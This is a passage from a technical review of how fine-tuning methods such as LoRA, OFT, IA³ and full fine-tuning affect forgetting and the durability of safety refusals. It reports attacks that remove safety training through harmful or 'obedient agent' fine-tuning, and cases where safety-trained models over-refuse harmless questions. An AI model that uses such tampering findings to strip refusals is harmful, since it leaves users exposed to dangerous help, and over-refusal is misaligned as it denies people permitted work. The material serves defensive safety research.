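The results above come from supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates written answers. Huang and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, in which the model is rewarded for correct answers it produces itself. On Qwen mathematics, full fine-tuning, OFT and LoRA gained 12.27, 12.60 and 11.63 points, and their general scores rose by 1.71, 1.93 and 1.30. In medicine, OFT kept its general score while the other two lost about four points, but on Llama mathematics OFT lost about three points and the others less than one. For full fine-tuning on Qwen mathematics, switching from imitation to reinforcement learning turned a 12.74-point loss in general score into the 1.71-point gain, a larger improvement than any from switching between OFT and LoRA.

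### Who has repeated the result

Three members of the team, Zeju Qiu, Weiyang Liu and Bernhard Schölkopf, had helped develop OFT and BOFT. This doesn't discredit the comparison, but it makes independent runs more valuable, especially since using the same learning rate for every method can favour one by accident.

Zhao and colleagues, a separate group, trained Qwen2.5-7B on the mathematics task three times using OFT with blocks of 32. The general score averaged 44.33, a loss of 2.64 points, with a standard deviation of only 0.07, so the small loss at this block size was not due to a lucky run. Their figures for LoRA and full fine-tuning match those of Huang and colleagues to the second decimal place, which suggests that Zhao and colleagues copied them. Their runs therefore confirm the OFT result but not the LoRA result, which still comes from single runs. They were also promoting a rotation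 method of their own.

### Distortion of activations

OFT might forget less simply because, at the same learning rate, it changes the model less. Huang and colleagues' measurements count against this explanation. For an input h to a layer in the original model, they compared the change in the layer's output with the output itself:

mean of ‖ΔWh‖² / mean of ‖W₀h‖²

over a set of general prompts. In one MLP matrix in layer 18, the ratio averaged 0.0078 for OFT and 0.0012 for both LoRA and full fine-tuning. OFT thus moved the outputs by roughly 9% of their length and the other two by about 3.5%, yet OFT forgot less.

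Huang and colleagues suggest that a model's general ability depends on how its activations are arranged relative to one another. Let the rows of X₀ be the activations that a set of prompts produces in the original model, and let X₁ hold the activations after fine-tuning, both shifted to have a mean of zero. The Procrustes residual is

min ‖X₁R − X₀‖ / ‖X₀‖

where the minimum is over all orthogonal matrices R. Suppose two prompts produce (3, 0) and (−3, 0). If fine-tuning changes these to (0, 3) and (0, −3), a quarter turn lines them up again and the residual is 0. If it changes them to (0, 1) and (0, −1), no rotation can restore their length, and the residual is 2/3.

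OFT does not guarantee a small residual. It rotates a layer's inputs, and the weight matrix W may stretch the rotated inputs by a different factor than it stretched the originals. The second case arises, for example, when W has rows (3, 0) and (0, 1), the inputs are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and OFT multiplies W on the right by a quarter turn. The outputs then shrink from length 3 to length 1. OFT's low distortion is therefore an experimental finding, not a consequence of the algebra.

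The team also measured Gram distortion, which is the relative change in the cosines between all pairs of activations, and CKA, a similarity score that equals 1 when the arrangement of activations is unchanged apart from rotation and overall scale. The table gives averages for the layer-18 matrix across both models and both subjects. MiLoRA is a version of LoRA that starts from the weakest singular directions of W.

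| Method | Procrustes residual | Gram distortion | CKA | General points lost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| OFT | 0.128 | 0.191 | 0.934 | 7.81 |
| LoRA | 0.181 | 0.243 | 0.856 | 15.97 |
| MiLoRA | 0.164 | 0.248 | 0.865 | 16.35 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.164 | 0.250 | 0.865 | 17.31 |
| PiSSA | 0.438 | 0.866 | 0.440 | 34.56 |

Recalculating the last column from the benchmark scores gives the same figures except for OFT's, where blocks of 32 give 8.93. OFT had the lowest residual in all eight matrices the team examined.

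Across eight matrices in each of 20 fine-tuned models, forgetting had a correlation of 0.71 with the Procrustes residual, 0.49 with Gram distortion and −0.76 with CKA. However, these 160 data points include only one forgetting score per model, and PiSSA is an extreme case on every measure. Among the other methods, LoRA distorted the activations slightly more than full fine-tuning and forgot slightly less. Huang and colleagues describe the measures as diagnostics, not a causal theory. For example, a badly chosen learning rate could cause both the distortion and the forgetting.

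### Rewinding a rotation

Fine-tuning often changes a model more than it needs to. Huang and colleagues found that moving a fine-tuned model part of the way back towards the original could recover general ability while keeping most of what the model had learned during fine-tuning. Stopping training early was not a substitute, because earlier checkpoints from the same run did not offer the same trade-off.

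For an additive update, rewinding means replacing ΔW with αΔW, where α lies between 0 and 1. Doing this to a rotation would give a matrix that is no longer orthogonal. Huang and colleagues instead shrink OFT's generator Q before applying the Cayley transform:

R(α) = (I + √α Q)(I − √α Q)⁻¹

R(α) stays orthogonal for every α. Q is multiplied by √α because their measure of a rotation's strength, 1 − cos θ, is about θ²/2 for small angles. Since θ is roughly proportional to Q, this multiplies the strength by about α. In the plane, setting α = 0.3 reduces the rotation at q = 0.1 from 11.4 degrees to 6.3.

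When Qwen was fine-tuned on mathematics using OFT with blocks of 32, the finished model scored 46.93 in mathematics and 44.37 in general ability. At α = 0.3, it scored 45.77 in mathematics, keeping 90% of its gain, and 48.64 in general ability, above the original model's 46.97.

Straight-line rewinding of the same model gave 43.93 and 43.91 at α = 0.3. An error in this experiment seems a more likely explanation for the gap between the two paths' scores than a large benefit from preserving orthogonality. The straight-line scores stayed near 44 on both measures from α = 0.1 to α = 0.9, but they should not be flat along a path from the original model, which scored 35.30 in mathematics, to one that scored 46.93. The two paths also nearly coincide when the rotation is small. For an 11.4-degree rotation, the midpoint of the straight line shortens a vector by only 0.5%.

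The later layers had much larger generators than the early ones, so Huang and colleagues also tried shrinking each layer's generator to the strength of the weakest layer's. This gave OFT scores of 47.83 in mathematics and 46.86 in general ability, without a search for the best α. The equivalent procedure raised rank-8 LoRA's mathematics score from 42.47 to 44.93 and its general score from 39.22 to 43.11. Rewinding is therefore useful for both forms, though OFT still scored higher after it.

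A developer could use the same procedure to recover lost refusals, since setting α to 0 restores the original weights and their safety training. The team measured only capability, so how quickly refusals return along OFT's path is unknown.

### The capability cost of safety training

Safety training can also make a model worse at other things. In two 2025 papers, teaching refusals with LoRA reduced capability less than teaching them with full fine-tuning did.

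*Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (Mou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) trained three chat models on 4,000 jailbreak prompts paired with safe answers. It also tested full fine-tuning on a mixture of these and 12,000 ordinary examples, a common way to protect general ability. The table gives ASR on WildJailbreak, a set of jailbreak prompts, and scores on MMLU and the mathematics test MATH-500.

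| Model and safety training | ASR | MMLU | MATH-500 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-7B: original | 40.05% | 70.43 | 71.2 |
| Full, safety data only | 0.05% | 67.22 | 60.4 |
| Full, mixed data | 16.25% | 68.84 | 61.4 |
| LoRA, safety data only | 7.80% | 69.47 | 70.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B: original | 18.30% | 54.48 | 45.8 |
| Full, safety data only | 0.05% | 9.34 | 32.6 |
| Full, mixed data | 15.30% | 63.41 | 42.0 |
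| LoRA, safety data only | 0.45% | 53.49 | 45.6 |
| Mistral-7B: original | 56.70% | 56.81 | 10.0 |
| Full, safety data only | 0.00% | 6.25 | 0.4 |
| Full, mixed data | 29.35% | 55.50 | 14.4 |
| LoRA, safety data only | 7.15% | 53.36 | 12.6 |

The Llama result is the most persuasive because LoRA and full fine-tuning on safety data both brought ASR below 1%, but LoRA lowered MMLU by one point and full fine-tuning lowered it by 45. On the other two models, full fine-tuning reached a lower ASR than LoRA, so some of its larger drop in capability may reflect stronger safety training. An MMLU score of 9 is well below the 25 that guessing would give on a four-option test. The model had started refusing the questions more than it had forgotten the answers, and Mou and colleagues saw frequent refusals of harmless requests when they read the outputs.

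LoRA's advantage was smaller with direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to prefer the safe answer in each pair. On Qwen, LoRA preserved the full MATH-500 score but reduced ASR only to 29.4%. Full fine-tuning on the same pairs reduced ASR to 16.0% but lowered the MATH-500 score by about five points.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, trained three reasoning models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on harmful requests paired with refusals. They tested the models on mathematics, science and programming after each pass through the data. Full fine-tuning made the models safe but noticeably worse at reasoning. LoRA achieved similar safety and kept reasoning close to its original level, with slight losses for the 14B model in programming and the 8B model in mathematics. On the 14B model, a rank of 1 was enough, and training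 one of the three MLP matrices in only the middle third of the layers worked almost as well as training that matrix in every layer. They tested safety on plain harmful requests but not on jailbreaks.

### Rank and overlap as explanations

Xue and Mirzasoleiman attribute the difference to rank. They measured the stable rank of the full fine-tuning update, ‖ΔW‖²_F / ‖ΔW‖²₂, which is roughly the number of directions that carry most of a matrix's size. It is 10/9, or about 1.1, for the small matrix with singular values 3 and 1. The update's stable rank was between 40 and 100 for most layers of the 14B model, although a rank-1 update could teach the same refusals. They conjecture that the unneeded directions damage reasoning.

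Their theory treats the old ability and refusal as two linear maps that use input directions at right angles to each other. The refusal data contain faint noise along the old ability's directions, and the correct answers ignore it. Full fine-tuning, if it runs until it converges, learns to ignore those directions completely and so erases the old ability. LoRA must spend part of its rank r on refusal, which needs rank r_s, and can erase things only with what is left over. The resulting loss on the old task is at most about

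C(r − r_s) / d

where C is the loss of a model that always outputs zero and d is the stable rank of the old ability. If d = 100, r = 8 and refusal needs rank 1, the loss is at most 7% of C. Full fine-tuning loses at least all of C.

The theory depends on training until convergence. Gradient descent learns each direction at a rate proportional to the square of its signal, so if the noise is a tenth as strong as the refusal signal, erasing the old ability takes about a hundred times as long as learning to refuse. Stopping full fine-tuning between those two points would erase little of the old ability. The theory's assumption of separate directions is also doubtful, because Ponkshe and colleagues found that safety updates overlap with mathematics updates.

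The theory predicts that LoRA works less well when the old ability has a low rank. Xue and Mirzasoleiman tested this on Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small chat model, because they considered following instructions simpler than reasoning. LoRA failed to give a good trade-off there, as predicted, but it succeeded on Mou and colleagues' three chat models, which were also not reasoning models. The size of the model or the choice of tests may therefore explain the failure better than low rank does. The two papers also differ on the effect of LoRA's own rank. Mou and colleagues found that very small ranks reduced capability slightly more than larger ones did.

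Mou and colleagues attribute LoRA's advantage to its update overlapping little with the original weights. They took the eight leading input directions of the update and of the original matrix, and recorded the largest cosine between a direction from one set and a direction from the other. This cosine was usually below 0.1 for LoRA and above 0.4 for full fine-tuning. They conclude that LoRA puts safety in a subspace almost at right angles to the model's existing abilities.

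That conclusion is too strong. Random directions in a space of 4096 dimensions typically give a largest cosine of about 0.04, so a value below 0.1 shows only that LoRA does not favour the eight leading directions. The matrix has thousands of other directions, and if it is invertible, all its directions together span the whole input space, so no update can be at right angles to all of them. The activation measurements are better evidence. LoRA changed the weights more than full fine-tuning did in most layers, but it moved activations less on harmless prompts and more on jailbreaks.

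Neither team installed safety with a rotation. In Xue and Mirzasoleiman's linear model, a rotation would have to lose some of the old ability in order to learn refusal, because a matrix that holds both the old map and the refusal map has a larger Frobenius norm than one that holds only the old map, and a rotation cannot increase the norm. Real models have many layers and may avoid this problem. Neither set of capability scores measures whether refusals installed with LoRA survive later fine-tuning.

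### Intruder dimensions

Researchers once treated low overlap with the original directions as a warning sign. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) reported that LoRA can give a weight matrix new leading singular vectors, called intruder dimensions, that are nearly at right angles to all the original ones. The paper linked them to forgetting pretraining data. Full fine-tuning did not produce them in the same way.

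Later results don't fit a simple rule that unfamiliar directions cause forgetting. LoRA refusal training overlapped little with the leading directions and reduced capability only slightly, while PiSSA, which starts its update along those directions, caused the most forgetting of any method that Huang and colleagues tested. They also measured how unevenly each update disturbed the original singular directions, but among models trained by supervised fine-tuning, the rank correlation between this unevenness and forgetting was only 0.33.

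OFT leaves a matrix's left singular vectors and all its singular values unchanged, so it cannot create an intruder dimension on the output side. It can rotate the right singular vectors, on the input side, as far as its blocks allow. In Huang and colleagues' models, supervised fine-tuning with OFT rotated some of these vectors in certain layers much further than others, while reinforcement learning rotated them more evenly.

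### General ability as a stand-in for safety

OFT's capability scores are only weak evidence about its safety. A model represents harmful and ordinary prompts along many of the same directions, so a form that preserves general ability by disturbing the representations of ordinary prompts less may also preserve refusals.

OFT's best result came from the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, which has had no dedicated safety training that fine-tuning could undo. The instruction-tuned Llama model lost over 12 points of general ability with OFT. Huang and colleagues did not test refusals in either model and list safety evaluation as future work.

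Capability and safety can also change independently. Hossain and colleagues' attacks made models highly harmful with little loss of capability. In contrast, full fine-tuning on safety data cut the MMLU score of Mou and colleagues' Llama model to 9 and its attack success rate to almost zero. OFT beat LoRA most consistently on IFEval, but a high IFEval score could accompany weaker refusals because the benchmark measures obedience to instructions. Qi and colleagues undid GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety training by training it to be obedient.

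An average over many abilities can miss damage to one narrow behaviour. If a rank-1 update is enough to teach a model to refuse, an equally small change could plausibly stop it refusing while barely affecting its scores on tests of reasoning or factual knowledge.

Low activation distortion is no better a substitute. The Procrustes residual is by design zero when fine-tuning rotates all the activations together, even if a later harm detector does not rotate with them and misses harmful requests. Lee and colleagues' probe results also suggest that a model can lose its safety while keeping much of the arrangement that these measures track.

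## Experiments that vary the form of the later fine-tuning

Capability scores predict refusals poorly, so the best evidence comes from experiments that fine-tune the same safety-trained model with several forms of update and then test each version on harmful prompts. Most compare full fine-tuning with LoRA, or compare variants of LoRA. One large study includes IA³, a multiplicative form that rescales channels. No published study appears to include a rotation.

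### LoRA and IA³ on four chat models

Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency vs. Alignment*, chose their fine-tuning methods by popularity. Of the 49,982 adapter configurations they collected from Hugging Face, 48,007 used LoRA and 100 used IA³, the fifth most common method. They used LoRA and IA³ to fine-tune the chat versions of Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B. They also tested Prompt-Tuning and P-Tuning, which leave the model's weights unchanged and train extra vectors that go in front of the user's prompt.

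Each run used about 20,800 benign conversations from one of two public collections. Every method was tested with the same six combinations of dataset, training objective, learning rate and number of passes, though only four were possible on Gemma. Three runs of each combination produced 264 models. The team discarded 10 that produced invalid output and 19 that could no longer hold a coherent conversation.

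Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier from Meta, labels each model's answers to the 330 HEx-PHI prompts, and the safety score is the percentage it labels safe. Before fine-tuning, Llama scored 93.9, Gemma 92.1, Qwen 83.9 and Mistral 55.2. Fine-tuning lowered the score by an average of 2.58 points, which was not statistically significant. Models fine-tuned with IA³ were significantly safer than those fine-tuned with either prompt method, and models fine-tuned with LoRA were significantly safer than those fine-tuned with P-Tuning. The change in score had a standard deviation of 3.08 points under IA³ and 10.88 under P-Tuning.

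LoRA and IA³ did not differ significantly from each other, but the design allows at most 22 matched pairs of settings for the two methods, and a test on so few pairs can easily miss a difference of a few points. The paper's summary says both methods produced statistically significant safety gains, but LoRA's p-value was 0.0587, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

The team also varied the size of each method in one of the six combinations. The table gives the average change in safety score across the four models.

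| Method | Smallest size | Middle size | Largest size |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| LoRA (rank 4, 8 or 16) | +4.9 | +6.1 | +7.1 |
| Prompt-Tuning (20, 50 or 100 vectors) | −6.3 | −8.2 | −13.2 |
| P-Tuning (20, 50 or 100 vectors) | −15.3 | +2.3 | +2.6 |

IA³ has no size setting. It gained 1.0 point when it rescaled the queries, the values and the channels inside the MLP, and 0.9 when it rescaled the keys instead of the queries. LoRA, the additive method, therefore gained slightly more here. When GPT-4.1 judged the same answers, the gap between rank-4 LoRA and IA³ grew from 4.0 to 5.3 points. But changing the number of vectors in P-Tuning changed its score by over 17 points, so one arbitrary setting can matter more than the choice between LoRA and IA³.

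The change in safety depended heavily on the base model. Llama changed little under most methods, Qwen improved slightly, and Gemma was the only model with a significant average decline. Mistral varied most, with a standard deviation of 14.81 points compared with 5.82 for Qwen. Mistral often became safer with LoRA and IA³ and much less safe with P-Tuning.

Mistral probably accounts for most of LoRA's average gain. Qwen and Gemma stayed near zero with LoRA and IA³, and Llama had only six points left to gain. Mistral had 45 points to gain because its developer released it without safety-specific training, so its gain is weak evidence about how well LoRA preserves refusals that a developer has deliberately trained into a model.

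When the team repeated the experiment with 96 models fine-tuned on programming tasks, safety fell significantly overall. Models tuned with LoRA or IA³ again usually stayed closer to the original score than those tuned with the prompt methods.

Other studies of benign LoRA training found opposite effects on safety in different settings. *HyperSafe* (2026) reports that LoRA raised average harmful rates from 1–5% to 19–31%. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a three-billion-parameter Llama model refused 82% of harmful requests before benign LoRA training and 95% after.

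### Did IA³ learn anything?

IA³'s spread may be small only because it barely changed the models. Taraghi and colleagues used the same two learning rates for every method, and four of the six combinations used the lower one, 0.00002. IA³ multiplies each channel by a learned number that starts at one, so at that rate Adam would need about 5,000 steps in the same direction to change a channel by 10%.

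Taraghi and colleagues found a similar pattern when they gave the models 15,876 questions designed to reveal social bias. In the combination used for the size tests, they report an average change of 0.000 in IA³'s accuracy, both on questions with enough context to answer and on questions without it. LoRA at rank 4 lost 0.059 on the questions without enough context.

The zeros could also be a mistake. When IA³ rescaled the keys instead of the queries, accuracy on the questions without enough context fell by 0.085. The two versions should behave similarly, because attention compares a query q with a key k by computing Σqᵢkᵢ, and multiplying qᵢ by some factor has the same effect on this sum as multiplying kᵢ by it. (The match is not exact in these models, because of how they encode word positions and because some of them share keys between queries.)

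### Why rescaling is a poor guide to rotation

IA³ and OFT both multiply the weights, but they change a harm detector in nearly opposite ways, since IA³ rescales its row and OFT rotates it. In the small example, the detector's row is (3, 0), its output on harmful requests is 3, and the model refuses when the output exceeds 2. Multiplying the row by 0.5, as IA³ can, halves the output to 1.5, and so does the 60-degree rotation, so the model no longer refuses in either case.

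After the rescaling, the row still points along (1, 0), so harmful requests still produce a larger output than any other input of the same length. The detector is less sensitive, but lowering the threshold to 1 would restore it exactly. After the rotation, the row keeps its full length but responds most strongly to (0.5, −0.87), so the model now refuses harmless requests that produce that input. Lowering the threshold to 1 would make it refuse harmful requests again but would not stop it from refusing the harmless ones.

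IA³'s rescaling inside the MLP acts on the inputs of the next matrix, so it can change the direction of that matrix's rows. But unlike a rotation, it cannot move a signal from one channel to another. The identity is the only matrix both methods can multiply by, because every other orthogonal diagonal matrix contains a −1, which the Cayley transform cannot produce.

The methods also differ in capacity. IA³ trains one parameter per channel, and OFT with blocks of 32 has 15.5 free parameters per channel. When Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics, IA³ lowered the score by 0.17 points, and OFT at that block size raised it by 11.63. A method may preserve safety training only because it learns almost nothing from the fine-tuning.

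One part of the case for OFT also applies to IA³. IA³ rescales channels inside the MLP, which changes the input to every row of the next matrix, so it cannot weaken one row's response to a channel without weakening all the others'. If this sharing protects refusals under OFT, it should protect them under IA³ too. IA³'s good safety scores are consistent with that, but equally consistent with its update being too small to do any damage.

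### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

The largest comparison of full fine-tuning with LoRA comes from TamperBench, in which Hossain and colleagues searched separately for the most damaging settings of each attack on each model. They used StrongREJECT to score answers from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answer was. After training on harmful data, the 21 models averaged 0.82 with full fine-tuning and 0.81 with LoRA.

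Each form had its own search, so a learning rate that suited only one of them cannot explain the result. For a determined attacker, the two forms are practically interchangeable, though LoRA needs fewer computing resources. LoRA attacks also worked on larger models, with scores of 0.86 for Qwen3-32B and 0.93 for Llama-3-70B-Instruct.

A worst-case score is much less informative about ordinary customers. Suppose full fine-tuning destroyed refusals at all 40 settings in a search and LoRA did so at only one. Both would get the same score, although a customer who chose a setting without trying to cause harm would be far less likely to destroy refusals with LoRA.

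Hossain and colleagues also used both forms to fine-tune on benign data, again choosing the most damaging settings. Both increased harmfulness with little loss of capability. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the average harmfulness score was 0.35 after benign training and 0.85 after malicious attacks.

The limit on lost capability matters because, without it, the form of fine-tuning that damages a model's capabilities most could look the most dangerous. When the search had no such limit, it favoured a version of Qwen3-8B whose score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test, had fallen from 59% to 18% under full fine-tuning. That model complied with harmful requests but probably could not have given much useful help.

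Smaller studies disagree about which form does more damage. In Springer and colleagues' experiments, this depended on the model and the data. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026) reports an average unsafety score of 0.71 after full fine-tuning and 0.75 after a LoRA-based method, but the two methods also used different training objectives.

*SaLoRA* (2025) compares additive methods with one another. Plain LoRA, PiSSA and DoRA all weakened safety, even when the training data contained nothing harmful. DoRA is partly multiplicative because it combines a LoRA update with a separate trained rescaling of the weight vectors, but this rescaling was not enough to protect refusals.

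*SPQR* (2025) reports that benign LoRA training generally damaged the safety of image generators less than other benign fine-tuning did. It attributes this to LoRA making small updates, mostly to certain attention layers. Higher ranks did more damage. In the language models that Taraghi and colleagues tested, the average safety score instead rose with rank, though the differences between ranks were not significant. Rank alone therefore does not predict the damage. LoRA's advantage in *SPQR* could come from smaller updates or fewer trained layers rather than from any special property of low-rank addition.

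### Comparing safety at equal task gain

Vishnubhotla and colleagues argue that researchers running safety experiments should choose training settings that make the model better at a task, since that is why people fine-tune. In much of the earlier work, researchers chose the learning rate, rank and length of training more or less arbitrarily, and often did not report whether the model had learned the task.

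This matters for comparing forms because a form that learns more slowly will often do less damage in the same number of steps. The invented figures below show how this can reverse a conclusion. Both forms start from the same model, and accuracy means accuracy on the task the customer wants the model to learn.

| Training steps | Form A: accuracy | Form A: ASR | Form B: accuracy | Form B: ASR |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
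| 0 | 40% | 5% | 40% | 5% |
| 100 | 50% | 8% | 44% | 8% |
| 200 | 60% | 16% | 50% | 13% |
| 300 | 66% | 24% | 56% | 18% |

Form A is safer at every level of accuracy that both forms reach after training begins, although form B has the lower ASR after 300 steps (18% against 24%). A customer who needs 50% accuracy can stop training form A after 100 steps, at an ASR of 8%, but has to train form B for 200 steps, at an ASR of 13%. At 56% accuracy, form B's ASR is 18%, and form A's would be about 13%, interpolating between its checkpoints.

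Comparing the forms requires the whole curve of ASR against accuracy for each one, because the ratio of the rise in ASR to the gain in accuracy depends on when training stops. For form A, this ratio is 0.3 after 100 steps and 0.73 after 300.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues' own results contain a reversal. They compared LoRA with SafeLoRA, which takes a finished LoRA update and projects parts of it onto directions that separate a safety-trained model from its counterpart without safety training. They reported the most accurate checkpoint for LoRA, and both the safest and the most accurate checkpoints for SafeLoRA. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B after training on GSM8K or on 10,000 science questions.

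| Model | GSM8K: accuracy | GSM8K: harmful answers | Science: accuracy | Science: harmful answers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original | 45.9% | 5.1% | 48.1% | 5.1% |
| LoRA | 68.5% | 6.9% | 74.1% | 3.6% |
| SafeLoRA, safest | 49.7% | 2.5% | 67.7% | 3.3% |
| SafeLoRA, most accurate | 67.8% | 3.2% | 69.9% | 6.7% |

On GSM8K, the safest SafeLoRA model learned only about a sixth of what LoRA learned, so its low rate of harmful answers is weak evidence on its own. The most accurate SafeLoRA model is better evidence because it nearly matched LoRA's accuracy while giving less than half as many harmful answers.

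On the science questions, the safest SafeLoRA model seems slightly safer than LoRA but was over six points less accurate. The most accurate SafeLoRA model was still four points less accurate than LoRA and gave nearly twice as many harmful answers. Reporting only the safest checkpoint would have made SafeLoRA look like an improvement on both tasks.

In these experiments, safety generally worsened during the first two passes through the data and then improved, while accuracy kept rising. The two 8-billion-parameter models ended training about as harmful as the original models. Vishnubhotla and colleagues do not know why safety recovered. If safety falls and recovers at different speeds under different forms, a test after two passes could measure one form at its least safe and another after it had recovered.

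Few comparisons of forms meet this standard. Taraghi and colleagues excluded models that had become useless but did not match the remaining models on what they had learned. They found that safety and conversational quality tended to rise together overall, but that the relationship was weaker or even negative for LoRA and especially IA³. The safest IA³ models may therefore have been among those that improved least.

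TamperBench limits how much general ability a model can lose, but a benign run that taught the model nothing about its task would also meet that limit. Recent studies of benign LoRA training still often stop training after a fixed number of steps. The main comparison in *Safety Offset Learning* (October 2026) stops after 300 steps, and the paper makes no claim about usefulness beyond what it tests.

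Some forms cannot be compared at the same gain. If IA³ cannot improve a model's mathematics, more training will not bring it to the gain that OFT reaches. A fair report would then give the largest gain each form reached and compare safety only at gains that both forms reached.

### Other differences that can look like an effect of form

The learning rate is the hardest setting to choose fairly. Mou and colleagues used a rate ten times higher for LoRA than for full fine-tuning because they had found that high rates cause catastrophic forgetting in full fine-tuning, while low rates make LoRA learn slowly. Springer and colleagues used the same rate for both forms. Neither choice is neutral, because the same rate moves the weights by different amounts in different forms, and different rates can favour whichever form the experimenters tuned more carefully. The fairest option is to search separately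 for each form with the same number of trials, as Hossain and colleagues did for attacks.

Different forms of fine-tuning are often applied to different layers. Full fine-tuning usually changes every matrix in the model, while many LoRA experiments change only the query and value matrices. Any safety advantage for LoRA might therefore come from leaving the MLP unchanged, and full fine-tuning of only the query and value matrices might have the same advantage. Vishnubhotla and colleagues tried LoRA on those two matrices and on all the linear layers, but they did not test another form.

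The number of trained values raises a similar problem. Taraghi and colleagues used common or default settings for each method instead of matching this number across methods. Matching it would make the comparison fairer, but methods with equal numbers of trained values can still allow very different kinds of update, as the counts for LoRA and OFT show.

The choice of judge can change the measured result even when the model's answers stay the same. Hossain and colleagues scored their attacked models with two versions of StrongREJECT, one based on GPT-4o-mini and the other on a smaller model trained to imitate such scores. After malicious attacks, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's average score was 0.85 with the GPT-4o-mini version and 0.76 with the smaller model. This difference of 0.09 is nine times the gap between full fine-tuning and LoRA.

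Judges can also differ on whether a model has become more or less safe. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained a small Llama model on Alpaca, Llama Guard 3 flagged fewer answers as harmful after the fifth pass than after the first, but a judge that measures compliance showed that the model was refusing less.

A judge's mistakes are especially misleading if one form of update triggers more of them. Llama Guard wrongly labels single-letter replies unsafe, which helped raise Qwen-3-4B's apparent rate of harmful answers from 27.0% to 48.7% after LoRA training on multiple-choice science questions. OFT preserved instruction-following better than LoRA in Huang and colleagues' tests. If OFT also produced fewer of these meaningless replies, it could look safer without refusing more requests. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend reporting perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is under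 a language model, so that readers can spot incoherent answers.

Small differences may also be noise. If a model gives unsafe answers to 20% of 330 prompts, the standard error is √(0.2 × 0.8 / 330), or about 2.2 percentage points. If two models are tested on separate sets of this size, a difference of up to about six points could be due to chance. Testing both on the same prompts reduces this uncertainty, and repeating the training shows how much the results vary between runs.

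Comparing results from different papers makes all these problems worse. *SafeTuneBed* (Hossain, Vajpayee and Rambhatla, 2025) reports that over 60% of 24 recent defences used a combination of datasets that no other defence in the group had used. The benchmark, an earlier version of TamperBench, standardises the data and the tests, but its experiments all use LoRA on Llama-2-7B-Chat, so they cannot separate the effects of different forms.

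### The missing safety test of OFT

No one appears to have published an experiment that fine-tunes the same safety-trained model with LoRA and with OFT or BOFT, then compares how well the resulting models refuse harmful requests. There is therefore no direct experimental evidence on whether orthogonal fine-tuning preserves safety better or worse than LoRA.

One reason may be that few people use OFT. It was not among the five most common methods in Taraghi and colleagues' survey of Hugging Face, so at most 100 of the nearly 50,000 adapters surveyed used it. Safety researchers have concentrated on LoRA, which accounted for 96% of the adapters.

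Huang and colleagues did not test refusals, but the models they trained could be used for a first comparison. Giving harmful prompts to their fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct models would show whether refusals differ between forms of update. The comparison would not be at equal task gain, because OFT slightly improved that model's performance in mathematics while LoRA made it worse.

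## Experiments that vary how safety is installed or hardened

No one appears to have published a direct test of whether refusals taught by LoRA, full fine-tuning or OFT last equally long under the same later fine-tuning. Even a comparison of just LoRA and full fine-tuning seems to be missing.

### Durability by form of installation

The two studies in which LoRA safety training reduced capability less did not test their models after later task training. Xue and Mirzasoleiman warn against confusing their result with one about fine-tuning a model that is already safe. Mou and colleagues did train models repeatedly. They split 15 types of jailbreak into three groups and added LoRA safety training for one group at a time. Llama-3.1-8B's attack success rate on WildJailbreak fell from 18.3% to 10.8%, then 5.8%, then 1.5%. With full fine-tuning it ended at 8.7%, but those runs used direct preference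 optimisation while the LoRA runs imitated written refusals, so the training objective differed as well as the form of the update. Every round also taught refusal, so the study did not test whether earlier safety training survives later training that works against it.

The durability of safety training can vary widely even when the algebraic form of the fine-tuning update stays the same. In *LoX*, Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave copies of Llama-2-7B different amounts of safety training and then fine-tuned them on GSM8K. The attack success rate afterwards was 33% for the copy trained on 22,500 safety examples and 15% for the copy trained on 65,600.

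They then strengthened the second copy without training it further. If W₀ is a matrix before safety training and ΔW is the safety update, their method, LoX, replaces W₀ + ΔW with

W₀ + ΔW + αPΔW

where P projects onto the k leading output directions of ΔW. With their settings, k = 6 and α = 1.25, the update's six largest singular values become 2.25 times as large and the rest stay the same. The table gives ASR after full safety training and various kinds of later fine-tuning.

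| Later fine-tuning data | Without LoX | With LoX |
|---|---:|---:|
| GSM8K | 11% | 0% |
| Alpaca | 32% | 9% |
| Dolly | 52% | 7% |
| "Obedient agent" examples | 84% | 42% |
| Openly harmful examples | 63% | 9% |

After training, accuracy on GSM8K was almost the same with LoX (36.5%) as without it (37.1%), so the stronger safety update did not stop the model from learning. A comparison of algebraic forms would have to report the size of each safety update, because a form that happened to produce larger updates could look inherently more durable.

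LoX's success suggests that LoRA might install longer-lasting refusals than full fine-tuning does, because LoRA concentrates the whole update in a few directions. But a compact update is also easier to cancel. A later rank-8 update can completely remove a rank-8 safety update, while removing one spread over hundreds of directions would take a much higher rank. An experiment is needed to determine which effect is larger.

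Applying LoX to a safety update installed by rotation would break the orthogonality, because LoX stretches only part of ΔW. A developer could instead enlarge the generator Q, which is the reverse of rewinding a rotation. A rotation can change W by at most twice W's Frobenius norm, but a typical fine-tuning update is probably far below that limit.

### Separate safety adapters

A developer can also keep safety training in a separate adapter instead of merging it into the weights. If the safety adapter adds S to a weight matrix W and a task adapter adds T, the result is W + S + T. Anyone who has the separate parts can remove S or put it back without changing T.

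Rotations are less convenient because their order matters in three or more dimensions. Suppose rotation A turns (1, 0, 0) to (0, 1, 0), while rotation B turns (0, 1, 0) to (0, 0, 1) and leaves (1, 0, 0) alone. Applying A then B sends (1, 0, 0) to (0, 0, 1), but applying B then A sends it to (0, 1, 0). A safety rotation trained on the original model could therefore act differently if a developer reapplied it after a task rotation. An additive adapter avoids this problem, but it can still work less well after task training because its layer may receive different inputs.

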